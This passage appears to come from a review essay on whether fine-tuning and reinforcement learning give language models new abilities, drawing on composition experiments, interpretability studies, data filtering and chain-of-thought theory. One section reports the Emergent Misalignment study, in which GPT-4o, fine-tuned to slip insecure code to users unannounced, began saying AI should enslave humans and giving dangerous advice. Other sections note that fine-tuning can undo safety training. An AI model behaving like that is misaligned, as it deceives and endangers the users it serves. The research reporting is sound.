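A mathematical argument in the same paper explains how a model can be almost perfect on single operations and still fail when it has to combine them. Call an operation together with its input a situation. Let $q(c)$ be how often situation $c$ occurs in single-skill training, and $\mu_t(c)$ how often it occurs at step $t$ of a combined task if the model has made no mistake so far. If the model's error rate on single-skill problems is $\epsilon$ and a combined task has $T$ steps, then

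$$P(\text{failure}) \le C\,\epsilon, \qquad C = \max_c \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(c)}{q(c)}$$

If every situation is exactly as common in training as in the combined tasks, $C$ equals $T$. A model with an error rate of 1 per cent then fails at most 20 per cent of 20-step tasks. But $C$ can be far larger. Suppose one kind of situation, such as deleting an item immediately after a long run of insertions, makes up a fifth of the steps in combined tasks but only a thousandth of the single-skill problems. A model that always gets it wrong can still score 99.9 per cent on single skills. If these situations come up independently, the model fails about 99 per cent of 20-step tasks.

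Some situations never occur in single-skill training. A task with several branches may give the model a choice of which operation to do next, which a problem with one operation never does. Perfect accuracy on single operations therefore doesn't guarantee success on branched tasks.

Conversely, good results on combined tasks guarantee good results on single operations if a mistake at the first step always spoils the final answer and the single operations resemble the ones that combined tasks begin with. Under these conditions, a model that fails 10 per cent of combined tasks can't be making first-step mistakes more than 10 per cent of the time. These are worst-case guarantees, so they show why combining skills can fail but can't be used to predict how often a particular model will fail.

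### More reliable parts

As the earlier example of a 20-step task showed, a model can start completing long tasks just by getting more reliable at each step, without learning anything about how to combine steps. Even in a task with five independent steps, raising the success rate per step from 60 to 95 per cent raises the rate for the whole task from 8 to 77 per cent.

People who think reinforcement learning only makes old abilities more reliable find this argument appealing, because it explains how a more reliable old ability can look like a new one. Researchers can also use it to predict how accurate a model should be on combinations of skills if the individual skills are all that limit it, and then check that prediction.

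Yuan's model that practised on single functions got them right about 90 per cent of the time. If mistakes on single functions were its only problem, it would have solved about 81 per cent of two-function problems and 73 per cent of three-function problems. It solved fewer than 25 per cent of the two-function problems and almost none of the three-function ones, so those mistakes don't explain its low scores.

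Krishnamurthy's models that worked backwards were nearly perfect at finding the starting number in problems of two to five steps. If each step were independently that reliable, they should have solved more than 90 per cent of the problems with six to nine steps, but before reinforcement learning they solved only 38.9 per cent. Reinforcement learning on the short problems lowered this to 25.6 per cent, while reinforcement learning on the long ones raised it to 96 per cent. The models seem to have needed practice at applying the method over more steps, which they didn't get from perfecting the individual steps.

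A shortfall of this kind doesn't always mean that the model can't combine skills. *Debugging code world models* (2026) reports a test of 15 of Yuan's string functions on a model that predicts what a program will do. The model averaged 95.3 per cent on single functions. Multiplying that rate over five steps gives an expected score of about 79 per cent on five nested functions, but the model scored 25 per cent. It could follow nesting, because it was right every time on five nested functions that worked on numbers, lists and other kinds of data. Several of the string functions make the string longer, which may make later steps harder than the first. The multiplication assumes that a step is equally hard wherever it comes, which is often false in these experiments.

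The arithmetic is sound, but the argument fits some tasks better than others. It works for long tasks in which a model already keeps track of its place and fails because of occasional mistakes. It doesn't explain what Yuan's model learned from pairs.

### A new skill or an old one done better

Yuan and colleagues define a new skill as a new reasoning strategy that combines existing abilities to solve problems the model couldn't solve before, and by that definition their model learned one. Krishnamurthy and colleagues count learning to chain more parts together as an improvement to a strategy the model already had. The two teams would probably describe the same gain differently, so their disagreement is partly about definitions.

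The answer also depends on what counts as a part, though this choice changes only how we describe the model. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) uses 24 of Yuan's string functions and adds 10 "routing mechanisms" as separate atomic skills. If the rule for passing one function's output to the next is a part, then Yuan's starting model lacked a part, and reinforcement learning supplied or revived it. If only the functions count as parts, the model already had every part and learned to combine them.

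The choice of words can't explain why practice on single functions failed or why the model improved on Countdown. Both results suggest that the model learned something about carrying out a plan of several steps, separate from its skill at each step. A supporter of elicitation can still object that the model may have known this already. Llama 3.1 was presumably trained on a lot of computer code, which is full of functions applied to the results of other functions. Yuan's first stage then trained it on about 116,000 correct answers, all to problems with exactly one function. That may have taught it to look for one function and stop, which was its most common mistake afterwards. In that case, reinforcement learning on pairs of functions would have restored a habit that fine-tuning had suppressed.

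Researchers could test this by giving the original Llama the code for two or three nested functions and asking for the result. If it followed the nesting correctly, the gain from reinforcement learning would look much more like elicitation. If it failed as often as the fine-tuned model, the case for a new skill would be stronger. Even then, the skill would be new only to this model, since the reward never specified how to solve nested problems and the model had to learn this from its own attempts.

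### How the answer depends on the starting model

Qu explains that the conflicting pass@k results depend on what the starting model can already reach, and this explanation extends to combinations of skills. Qu measures that model's effective support for complete solutions and how well it carries out each part when a researcher supplies the intermediate result and names the operation to perform. The second measure is scored by the weakest part, since one unreliable step can spoil a solution.

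If a model has the component skills and often combines them into complete solutions, training amplifies solutions it already finds. If it has the skills but rarely or never combines them, the task is limited by composition. Training may then produce solutions that didn't appear even in large numbers of samples from the starting model, as long as the model occasionally earns a reward. If the model lacks some of the skills, the task is limited by acquisition, and the developer usually has to teach them first, for example by supervised fine-tuning or mid-training. A model that produces complete solutions but seems to lack the skills is probably guessing or using a different method from the one the researcher had in mind.

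Qu's experiment with five-digit strings used two operations. Operation F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any tens. Applying F and then G to 52814 gives 28145 and then 58145. Each problem had two to four operations and included both F and G. Three small models received different preparation and then the same reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded before and after that training.

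| Taught beforehand | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 100 combinations | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 300 combinations | 0.3 → 17.2 | 0.1 → 23.4 | 0.5 → 39.9 |
| F and G separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 4.6 → 31.1 |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 75.1 → 98.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 19.2 → 86.8 |

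Perfect performance on both operations wasn't enough for the two Qwen models, which agrees with Krishnamurthy's result. They needed only a hundred combined examples to start succeeding, and reinforcement learning then multiplied their success rates by about seven. Gemma didn't need such examples because it already solved a few of the training problems. These results suggest a way to reconcile the earlier experiments. Yuan's model already solved pairs occasionally, so training could amplify those solutions, and the habit it strengthened carried over to deeper problems that the model had almost never solved.

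One result in the table also conflicts with Qu's scheme. The models taught F and then 300 combinations scored almost zero on G by itself, although they used G correctly within some complete solutions. Under the scheme, their scores on the parts meant that they were limited by acquisition and that reinforcement learning should have helped them little. It raised their success rates to between 17 and 40 per cent. Sampling complete solutions before that training did predict the gain, since the models solved between 2 and 9 per cent of the test problems at least once in 64 attempts. Qu therefore concedes that measuring the parts hasn't yet been shown to predict anything that sampling complete solutions doesn't.

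Sampling isn't a perfect guide either, since samples on the test problems gave no sign that Gemma would improve. Qu also has no principled way to set the thresholds between the three cases. The work is a recent preprint on models of at most 1.7 billion parameters and a task with two simple operations, so it is much better evidence that occasional success matters than that the full scheme is correct.

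Applying the scheme to ordinary mathematics or programming would be harder, because a proof can be divided into steps in many ways and nobody knows which division matches what the model does. Qu proposes giving a model the first few steps of a correct solution and measuring how often it finishes the rest. If its success rate jumps after one step, that step is probably where it gets stuck. The test doesn't require a complete list of skills, but it does require a correct solution, which may not exist for the hardest problems.

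## What refinement changes inside the network

To find out whether the equation solver now works out its answers differently, researchers have to examine the network as it runs. The methods are new and the results are incomplete, but they give more direct evidence of how the network computes than test scores do.

### Features, circuits and interventions

As a network processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, the activations. A single number in the list usually responds to many unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network to rewrite each list as a sum of a few patterns from a dictionary of thousands or millions. They call these patterns features, and many of them match something a person can name, such as Texas or the end of a line. A circuit is a set of parts that together produce one behaviour. A feature may be active at the right moment without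 having any effect, so researchers test it by removing it from the activations $x$ or by injecting it, which means adding its pattern $d$ at some strength $\alpha$:

$$x' = x + \alpha d$$

The network then continues from $x'$. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and features for Texas are active while it computes the answer. When the team replaced these with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". It had therefore identified the state first, although the team also found a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

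### What prediction can build

The same team studied how the model writes rhymes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line had begun, so the model had not waited until the last word to look for a rhyme. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model ended the line with "habit" instead and changed the words leading up to it. The same kind of intervention at other tokens had no effect. When they injected features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, the line ended in the injected word 70 per cent of the time.

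Features for planned words appeared in only about half of the poems examined. In the others, the model may have written without planning, or the dictionary may have lacked the right features.

Training on prediction would reward looking ahead. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* quotes one of the researchers, who gives the example that someone who studies the stars is "an astronomer". To predict "an" rather than "a", the model already needs some idea of the word after it.

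Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied a simpler task, deciding where to break a line in text of fixed width. The network receives tokens as ID numbers, which don't give their lengths. To predict a line break, the model has to count the characters so far in the line, estimate the line width from earlier lines, subtract the count from the width, and compare the result with the length of the next word. Claude 3.5 Haiku did this for widths from 15 to 150 characters, usually by the third line.

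The model stores the number of characters as a position along the helical curve that Astral Codex Ten mentioned. Attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between tokens, rotate this curve against a similar one for the line width, so that the two line up when the line is nearly full. Removing the six dimensions that hold the curve seriously impaired the model only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the stored count with a different one changed whether the model broke the line.

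Inserting "@@", which marks positions in lists of changes to computer code, made the model worse at predicting the next line break. Heads that normally measure from the previous line break also responded to the "@@".

Even next-token prediction in the narrowest sense can thus involve measuring and comparing lengths.

Neither study isolates the effect of pretraining, because Claude 3.5 Haiku had already been refined. This hardly matters for line breaks. Gurnee and colleagues report that even tiny models can do the task, and they cite earlier work that found the skill in the smallest of the Pythia base models. In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, a small network trained only to predict line breaks formed a counting curve fairly suddenly, just as its predictions became accurate. T-Tech's *Chasing the counting manifold in open LLMs* also found line-position features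 in openly available models. There is no similar evidence for rhyme planning. People often ask chatbots for poems, so refinement may have strengthened the planning or even produced it.

The examples are also successes picked from many attempts. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Gurnee and colleagues did not work out how the model determines the line width when earlier lines differ in length.

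The studies also give a reason not to trust a model's description of its own method. To add 36 and 59, Claude used one pathway to estimate that the sum was near 92 and another to work out that it ended in 5, then combined the results to get 95. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1, the method taught in school. This supports the commenter who objected to Byrnes's argument from readable chains of thought.

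### Wrappers and enlarged circuits

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, worked mainly with toy networks whose abilities they had chosen. In one experiment, a network learned to count certain letters in a string, mostly a's. The team then fine-tuned it to count b's. In some versions, every fine-tuning string contained exactly one more b than a, so the network could succeed by counting the a's as before and adding 1.

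The fine-tuned network could seem from its answers to have lost the ability to count a's. But when the fine-tuning updates were small, removing 5 to 15 neurons (the network's computing units) restored the ability. Jain and colleagues call the processing that fine-tuning added a "wrapper", a thin layer over an ability that is still there.

The researchers then moved closer to ordinary language, using models that wrote simple children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. A model that had seen twists in pretraining included one in 12 per cent of its stories after the first fine-tuning and in 56 per cent after only 30 steps of the second. A model that had seen none in pretraining also started at 12 per cent but reached only 31 per cent after the same number of steps. This suggests that the first fine-tuning suppressed the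 ability to write twists without removing it. If safety training works the same way, a customer who fine-tunes a model for an unrelated purpose may undo it by accident.

The toy experiment favoured wrappers because its strings contained an easy shortcut that used the network's old ability. Without the shortcut, larger updates sometimes changed the network's processing more deeply. The result shows that a model can keep an ability that no longer appears in its answers, but not that fine-tuning always leaves the ability intact.

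In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied a full-sized model, Llama 7B. They gave it a list of seven boxes and their contents, such as "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and had it complete "Box F contains the". A circuit of 72 attention heads reproduced the model's accuracy of 66 per cent when they replaced every other head's output with its average.

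The circuit works mainly by position. Some heads find the right object's position in the list, others pass that position to the end of the text, and a last group retrieves the object from there. The researchers confirmed this by copying activations from one text into another. When the question in the first text was about the third box listed, the model tended to name the third object in the second text, even if the question there was about a different box.

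Two versions of Llama fine-tuned on arithmetic were better than the original model at tracking which object was in which box. They scored 82 per cent, although nobody had trained them on this task. The 72 attention heads that did the tracking in the original model scored 73 and 72 per cent when run alone inside the fine-tuned versions, and each group of heads still did the same job. Copying the activations of the object-fetching heads from a fine-tuned model into the original raised the original's score to the fine-tuned model's level. This could hardly have worked unless both models encoded the information in much the same way.

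Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning enhances an existing mechanism, which seems a little too simple given their own figures. When they searched for the circuit afresh in the arithmetic models, they found 175 heads, roughly the old circuit plus a hundred more. The old heads alone account for less than half of the improvement from 66 to 82 per cent. The added heads did the same kinds of work as the old ones, so the method hadn't changed, but the circuit had more than doubled in size. The study covers one task and three fine-tuned models, none of them trained by reinforcement learning on this task or a similar one.

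### Following features through reinforcement learning

Features are hard to track through reinforcement learning if researchers train a separate dictionary for each saved stage of a model, because feature 500 in one dictionary does not correspond to feature 500 in the next. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, trained one dictionary on activations from all the stages together and kept it fixed, so they could follow any feature that grew or shrank from start to finish.

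Their main model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been refined before they trained it further on mathematics. The model earned a reward only if its answer was correct and was inside a required marker. They therefore graded its answers both strictly, by the same rule, and leniently, ignoring the marker. The table gives percentages.

| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Answers with the marker |
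|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 5.0 | 27.5 | 9.2 |
| After a short run | 17.5 | 30.8 | 53.3 |
| Before training, with grown features injected | 19.2 | 33.3 | 60.0 |

The short training run more than tripled the model's accuracy under the strict grade but barely improved it under the lenient one. In one of the paper's examples, the original model correctly gets 7 but leaves off the marker, while the trained model does essentially the same arithmetic and adds the marker.

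The features show a similar pattern. Those that grew were active on paragraph breaks, arithmetic signs and the symbols that set off formulas, while those that shrank were active on the people, objects and units in the problem. About 86 per cent of the growth came in the first 50 steps, and the changes were much larger near the network's output than in its early layers. Injecting the grown features into the untrained model matched the effect of the run. The paper's abstract reports that this recovered around 80 per cent of the gain, but the paper doesn't show how that figure was reached, and the gain is mostly an improvement in format.

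After another 2,000 training steps, lenient accuracy had risen from 0.300 to 0.408, and nearly every answer carried the marker. Du and colleagues call this a modest but genuine gain in reasoning. These scores are all multiples of 1/120, which suggests a test of 120 problems. If so, the model went from 36 correct answers to 49, and the difference could be partly luck.

They also checked whether training had produced new solutions. With another small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, they collected 29 grade-school problems that the base model got wrong when it always chose the likeliest token and that the trained model got right. The base model solved all 29 at least once in 64 samples, which is the usual pass@k pattern. It solved them in 23.5 per cent of attempts on average, so they were not hard for it, and the test gives little evidence about problems near the limit of its ability.

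Putting worked examples in the prompt also drew out more of what the base model could do, raising its score on GSM8K from 39.6 to 74.8 per cent, almost level with the trained model's 76.0. On the harder MATH500, the examples raised it only from 36.0 to 45.2 per cent, while the trained model reached 61.4. Prompting with examples therefore achieved nearly all of the gain from training on GSM8K and about a third of it on MATH500.

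#### Features that matter but can't be pasted in

Removing a small group of features tied to arithmetic from the trained model cut its lenient accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8 to 24.2 per cent. The model began to garble numbers, though its working still looked orderly. Removing a group of formatting features made almost no difference. The trained model therefore relied on the arithmetic features, but the best attempt to inject them into the base model raised its accuracy by only 0.06, compared with about 0.34 from reinforcement learning.

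Du and colleagues observed that these features stay active as the trained model writes but fade in the base model. Training may therefore have changed whatever sustains the features rather than the features themselves. The network would then be using existing features in a different computation, which neither "nothing new" nor "a new ability" describes very well.

The study can't rule out that reinforcement learning also created new features. Its dictionary misses about half of the variation in the activations, and new features could be in that half. The paper announces an artificial test designed to detect new features but reports no results from it. Models with 3 and 7 billion parameters showed the same growth in formatting features, but the results of removing features from these models were inconclusive about cause.

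### A narrow lesson with broad effects

Even if refinement mostly adjusts existing parts, its effects can extend well beyond what the training examples teach, as Jan Betley and colleagues found in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw. The examples contained nothing about politics, ethics or the future of AI.

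The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of eight, they classed about 20 per cent of its answers as misaligned. Some said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice to someone who was bored. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to these questions.

Two control copies of the model stayed normal. One was fine-tuned on secure code. The other was trained on the same flawed code, but with the requests rewritten so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. The code itself therefore can't be the cause. The two sets of flawed replies differed in what they implied about their writer, since an assistant that supplies flawed code on request is being helpful, while one that inserts it without telling the user is either careless or malicious.

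Researchers at OpenAI looked for the cause inside the network in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). They took a dictionary of features learned from the base model underlying GPT-4o and checked which ones became more active after fine-tuning of this kind. The most important feature, which they named "toxic persona", was most active in pretraining text on the words of morally dubious characters. Several others related to sarcasm and satire.

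Injecting the toxic persona feature into the original GPT-4o made it give misaligned answers, and suppressing the feature in the fine-tuned models made such answers rarer. Further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored normal behaviour. The broad change therefore seems to depend on a representation of a kind of character that pretraining had already built, not on thousands of separately learned bad opinions. This would also explain why a narrow set of examples had such wide effects, because making one character more likely changes the answer to every question that character would answer differently.

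A network may have such features because knowing what sort of person is speaking helps it predict the next word. Novels, court transcripts and online quarrels all contain people with different habits of speech. On this explanation, fine-tuning on concealed flaws acts like evidence about the speaker, except that it changes the parameters and so affects every later conversation. This goes beyond what the interventions prove, but it accounts for the result of the security-class control, in which the same code came from a blameless speaker.

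### Whether a change of character is a change in what the model does

This case fits the modest predictor view fairly well. The base model could already write a villain's lines, and fine-tuning made it do so more often. Fine-tuning didn't have to create a new circuit, and a small amount of training reversed the effect. Shanahan's description of a refined model as a slightly skewed version of the original fits well, except that the skew here was more than slight.

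But a base model writes as a villain when the text calls for one, while the fine-tuned model sometimes did so when a bored user asked for suggestions. Fine-tuning had changed the link between situation and behaviour, which is what a policy is. Similarly, a pharmacist who starts recommending doses she knows are lethal is no longer doing the same job, even though she has learned no new chemistry. For the person asking the question, most of what matters is which of its possible behaviours the model selects.

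The misaligned model's features and circuits are similar to the original's, but it responds differently to ordinary requests. Tests of its mathematics or general knowledge may not reveal this difference.

The same reasoning applies to the helpful assistant that developers want. If refinement produces it largely by making one kind of character dependable, then the assistant too is selected from what pretraining supplied, as the success of the URIAL prompt would suggest. That would not make the assistant superficial, but it would mean that the choice of pretraining text matters both for the facts and skills a model learns and for the characters that later training can bring out.

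## What curated data and changed algorithms alter

Before anyone fine-tunes a model, its developers choose the text it trains on, how it trains and how it turns probabilities into answers. These choices can have larger effects than fine-tuning, but people debating whether a refined model is still a predictor tend to overlook them, perhaps because most of the choices leave the next-token loss function unchanged.

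### How developers filter a corpus

Most pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Developers usually filter it much as Ettinger and colleagues did for Olmo 3. *AICC* (2025) also drops pages that match lists of banned addresses and words.

These steps discard most of the archive. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) measured how much text several filters kept. A filter for English kept 28.2 per cent, and a limit on repetition kept 45.3 per cent. The full set of simple rules behind the RefinedWeb corpus kept 13 per cent. DCLM-Baseline, which also removes duplicates and applies a quality classifier, kept 2.1 per cent.

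Nvidia sorts pages into groups from low to high quality. According to *Nemotron-H* (2025), the best group holds 554 billion tokens, or 8.8 per cent of the total. Nvidia then has language models rewrite good pages in other forms. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), rewriting the second-best group produced 2.1 trillion new tokens, and the team added pages translated from other languages. After training began, the team found that its classifiers had given high scores to some uninformative translations, such as adverts and everyday conversations.

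*Nemotron-CC* (2024) tests how much the choice of corpus matters by comparing models that differ only in their web text. Each model has 8 billion parameters and trained on a trillion tokens, 73 per cent from the corpus under test and 27 per cent from a fixed set of other sources, such as books and code. The table gives scores in per cent. MMLU is a set of exam questions from 57 subjects, and RACE tests reading comprehension.

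| Web corpus | Average of ten tests | MMLU | Commonsense questions | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM | 57.0 | 53.4 | 44.1 | 36.5 |
| Nemotron-CC, whole | 57.8 | 53.0 | 47.7 | 37.9 |
| Nemotron-CC, best part | 60.1 | 59.0 | 55.8 | 36.4 |

The best text helped a lot on exam and commonsense questions but not on reading comprehension. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) adds a fourth corpus, FineWeb-Edu, which averaged 53.2 per cent in the same kind of run. The 7-point gap between the best and worst corpora is larger than the gain from the paper's proposed change to the network's design.

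The same paper suggests why rewriting helps. In earlier experiments, a model that had seen a fact in identical words, even 100 times, often couldn't answer questions about it. A model trained on the same fact in varied wording learned it in a form it could use to answer them.

Selecting training text can also lower a model's average score. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) trained models with 1.34 billion parameters on different selections from DCLM. Random selection averaged 55.6 per cent on the tests, compared with 58.1 for the paper's own filter and 54.5 for an existing method called DSIR. DSIR scored slightly higher than random selection on the tests it targeted, but 4 points lower on the others.

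### Whether a filter adds an ability

All of these comparisons stop after a fixed amount of training. Mohri and colleagues asked what happens if a developer can train a model for as long as it keeps improving. They took a random 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl, made five filtered versions of it, and trained models of different sizes on each, often making many passes over the same text. They measured the models' loss on three cleaner collections of text.

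The smallest models did better with filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better with the unfiltered sample than with text from any of the five filters. Even adding documents with their words in random order lowered the loss of larger models after enough training, perhaps because "France" and "Paris" still appear together in a shuffled sentence about the French capital.

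Developers won't be able to stop filtering data anytime soon. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on their whole 240-trillion-token archive would overtake training on RefinedWeb at about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, 2,000 times more than the roughly $5 \times 10^{26}$ they estimate for the largest current pretraining runs. Their experiments cover only pretraining, and they warn that confident falsehoods could do damage that shuffled words don't.

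If the result holds at full scale, a quality filter mainly reduces the computation a model needs to learn. When computation is limited, that can still determine which tasks the model learns to do. In *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), a German model with 350 million parameters, trained on 200 billion tokens of filtered text, beat one with a billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens of random text. The smaller model needed about 30 per cent less computation and was still ahead after supervised fine-tuning.

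### Leaving a subject out

Developers can also filter out a subject on purpose. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out biology that might help someone make a biological weapon. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their stronger filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered one on questions about the subject, but no worse overall on unrelated tests.

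The team then fine-tuned the models on text from the missing field to try to restore the knowledge. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, while several hundred steps or fewer are enough to undo the safeguards that developers usually add after pretraining. Jain and colleagues similarly found that 30 steps of training largely brought back a model's plot twists. That model still had the ability to produce them, whereas the filtered models had to learn the subject.

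In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical content from the training data token by token, so a page about another subject could stay in the corpus without its medical sentences. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Removing whole documents instead was equivalent to cutting the computation by a factor of only about 30. The filtered models did no worse on multiple-choice questions about biology and other subjects.

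The effect grew with the size of the model. This is compatible with Mohri and colleagues' finding that filters matter less for large models, because both experiments suggest that larger models lose more when developers remove text. Mohri's larger models could learn from pages that smaller ones couldn't use, so they lost more when developers discarded those pages. In Rathi and Radford's experiment, the models trained on unfiltered text learned more medicine as their size increased, and those trained on filtered text fell further behind.

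It is less clear whether removing knowledge changes what a model does. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. The models could still apply a technical passage to a question, so they lacked mainly the facts. Similarly, a doctor who has never studied tropical diseases practises medicine the same way as other doctors, but has to look up how to treat malaria.

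The line between facts and abilities isn't always clear. When Rathi and Radford asked their token-filtered models common medical questions, a judging model rated the answers ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's, but also four times less coherent and relevant. The filtered models had no practice writing medical words during training, so they may have lacked some of the skill of discussing medicine as well as the facts. If a filter removed every worked calculation from a corpus, a model trained on it would lack the procedure for calculating, which a page of facts in the prompt wouldn't supply.

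### What reinforcement learning has to work with

The procedures a model learns in pretraining also affect what reinforcement learning can do with it later. This is hard to study in most published models because their makers don't disclose the pretraining text. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025, *Echo Chamber*) therefore pretrained their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, on mathematical text and up to three collections of worked solutions. Each collection had a recognisable format. The solutions in TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 use short programs, and those in OpenMathInstruct2 are written in ordinary language.

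The team then applied reinforcement learning with grade-school problems from GSM8K, rewarding only correct answers. A small model that had trained on all three collections at first answered in a mixture of formats. Within one pass through the problems, it wrote almost all its answers in the TinyGSM format, and its accuracy rose fastest during this change. Towards the end of training, it solved slightly fewer problems when given 64 attempts at each, much as Yue and colleagues had found with larger models.

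Training usually settled on the format in which the model was already most accurate, but not always. One small model wrote 62 per cent of its solutions in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28 per cent in the TinyGSM format, but training settled on TinyGSM. When the researchers doubled the OpenMathInstruct1 data in pretraining, training settled on that format instead, although the model was less accurate with it, and the final accuracy was lower. The billion-parameter model favoured ordinary language after pretraining on the same mixture that had led the small model to TinyGSM.

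Pretraining text also affected how much the models could do. The next table shows how often the billion-parameter models solved the harder MATH500 problems in one attempt. Reinforcement learning again used only the grade-school problems.

| Worked solutions in pretraining | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 4.8% | 9.6% |
| TinyGSM and four passes through OpenMathInstruct1 | 8.6% | 12.6% |
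| TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct2 | 33.4% | 43.6% |
| All three | 33.4% | 43.8% |

Reinforcement learning improved every model by 4 to 10 points, so its effect went beyond selecting a format for grade-school problems. But adding OpenMathInstruct2 to the pretraining text raised the score before reinforcement learning by almost 29 points. The dataset includes synthetic problems resembling those in MATH500, which probably explains much of the difference.

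Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, similarly found that improvement depends on habits of reasoning. They trained two 3-billion-parameter base models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, with the same reinforcement learning on Countdown, the number puzzle that Yuan and colleagues also used. Both started with low scores, but Qwen reached about 60 per cent and Llama 30.

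Before this training, Qwen already checked its results and abandoned failing approaches much more often than Llama did. A typical check was "8*35 is 280 which is too high". The team fine-tuned Llama on examples that showed these habits, then repeated the reinforcement learning, and Llama did as well as Qwen. Examples that showed these habits but reached wrong answers worked just as well as correct ones. Examples of the same length filled with placeholder tokens left Llama at 30 to 35 per cent, so longer answers alone didn't explain the gain.

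The team then tried to produce the same effect with more general text. They selected one set of mathematical web pages that showed many of these habits and another that showed few, and had a larger Qwen model rewrite both in the same format. Each set came to 8.3 million tokens, which is very little by pretraining standards. Llama again matched Qwen under reinforcement learning after further next-token training on the first set, but it improved little after training on the second.

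Because the sets were matched, the habits probably caused the difference, although the experiment covers only one game and small models. Reinforcement learning can reward checking only if the model sometimes checks. Adding text of this kind can move a model out of what Qu calls the acquisition-limited case. Next-token training on a few million tokens therefore determined whether a later stage with a different goal would work well.

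### What intermediate steps make possible

Chain of thought also changes what a model can do, and theorists have a precise account of how. Nearly all language models are transformers, networks that pass every token through a fixed number of layers. The layers work one after another, but each handles all positions in the text at once. A model with 64 layers that must answer in the very next token therefore gets 64 successive rounds of computation, however long the question is.

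Theorists compare such a network with $\mathsf{TC}^0$, the class of problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve for inputs of any length. The circuits may get wider as the input gets longer, and they may use gates that output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. They can add and multiply long numbers because much of that work can happen in parallel. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the field, reports that essentially all known results place transformers that answer immediately inside this class.

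Each token of a chain of thought goes back into the network as input, and all the layers run again. With 1,000 intermediate tokens, the 64-layer model gets up to 64,000 rounds in a row. If $n$ is the length of the input and $\mathsf{CoT}(t)$ is the set of problems a transformer can solve with about $t$ intermediate tokens, then

$$\mathsf{CoT}(0) \subseteq \mathsf{TC}^0 \subseteq \mathsf{P} = \mathsf{CoT}(\text{polynomial in } n)$$

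$\mathsf{P}$ contains every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. It includes sorting a list, finding the shortest route on a map and much everyday computing. The proofs typically have the transformer imitate a simple computer, using the written tokens to track the machine's state and memory and carry out its steps.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that a model gains little if the number of tokens it generates before answering grows only as the logarithm of the input length $n$. If that number grows in proportion to $n$, the model can recognise any pattern that a machine with a fixed number of states can check. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) proves that even small increases in the number of steps let the model solve problems it couldn't solve before.

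Suppose five cups start in the order A B C D E. Swapping the first two gives B A C D E, and then swapping the second and third gives B C A D E. Researchers believe, though nobody has proved, that no circuit of fixed depth can compute the final order for swap lists of every length. But a model that writes down the order after every swap needs only the last order and the next swap to continue. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) uses running results of this kind as the chain of thought in one of its test tasks.

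The theorem establishes that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them. This gap is large for the odd-or-even task that Tsilivis and colleagues studied. The task lies inside $\mathsf{TC}^0$, so the known limits don't rule out a model answering without intermediate steps. But models trained only on next-token prediction could hardly learn it when the training text contained few worked answers.

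The limits are firmer because they apply however a developer trains the model. If the researchers are right about the cups, no fine-tuning can make a fixed-depth transformer immediately give the final order for lists of every length. But a large enough network could do so for lists of up to 20 swaps, since the limits concern what happens as inputs grow.

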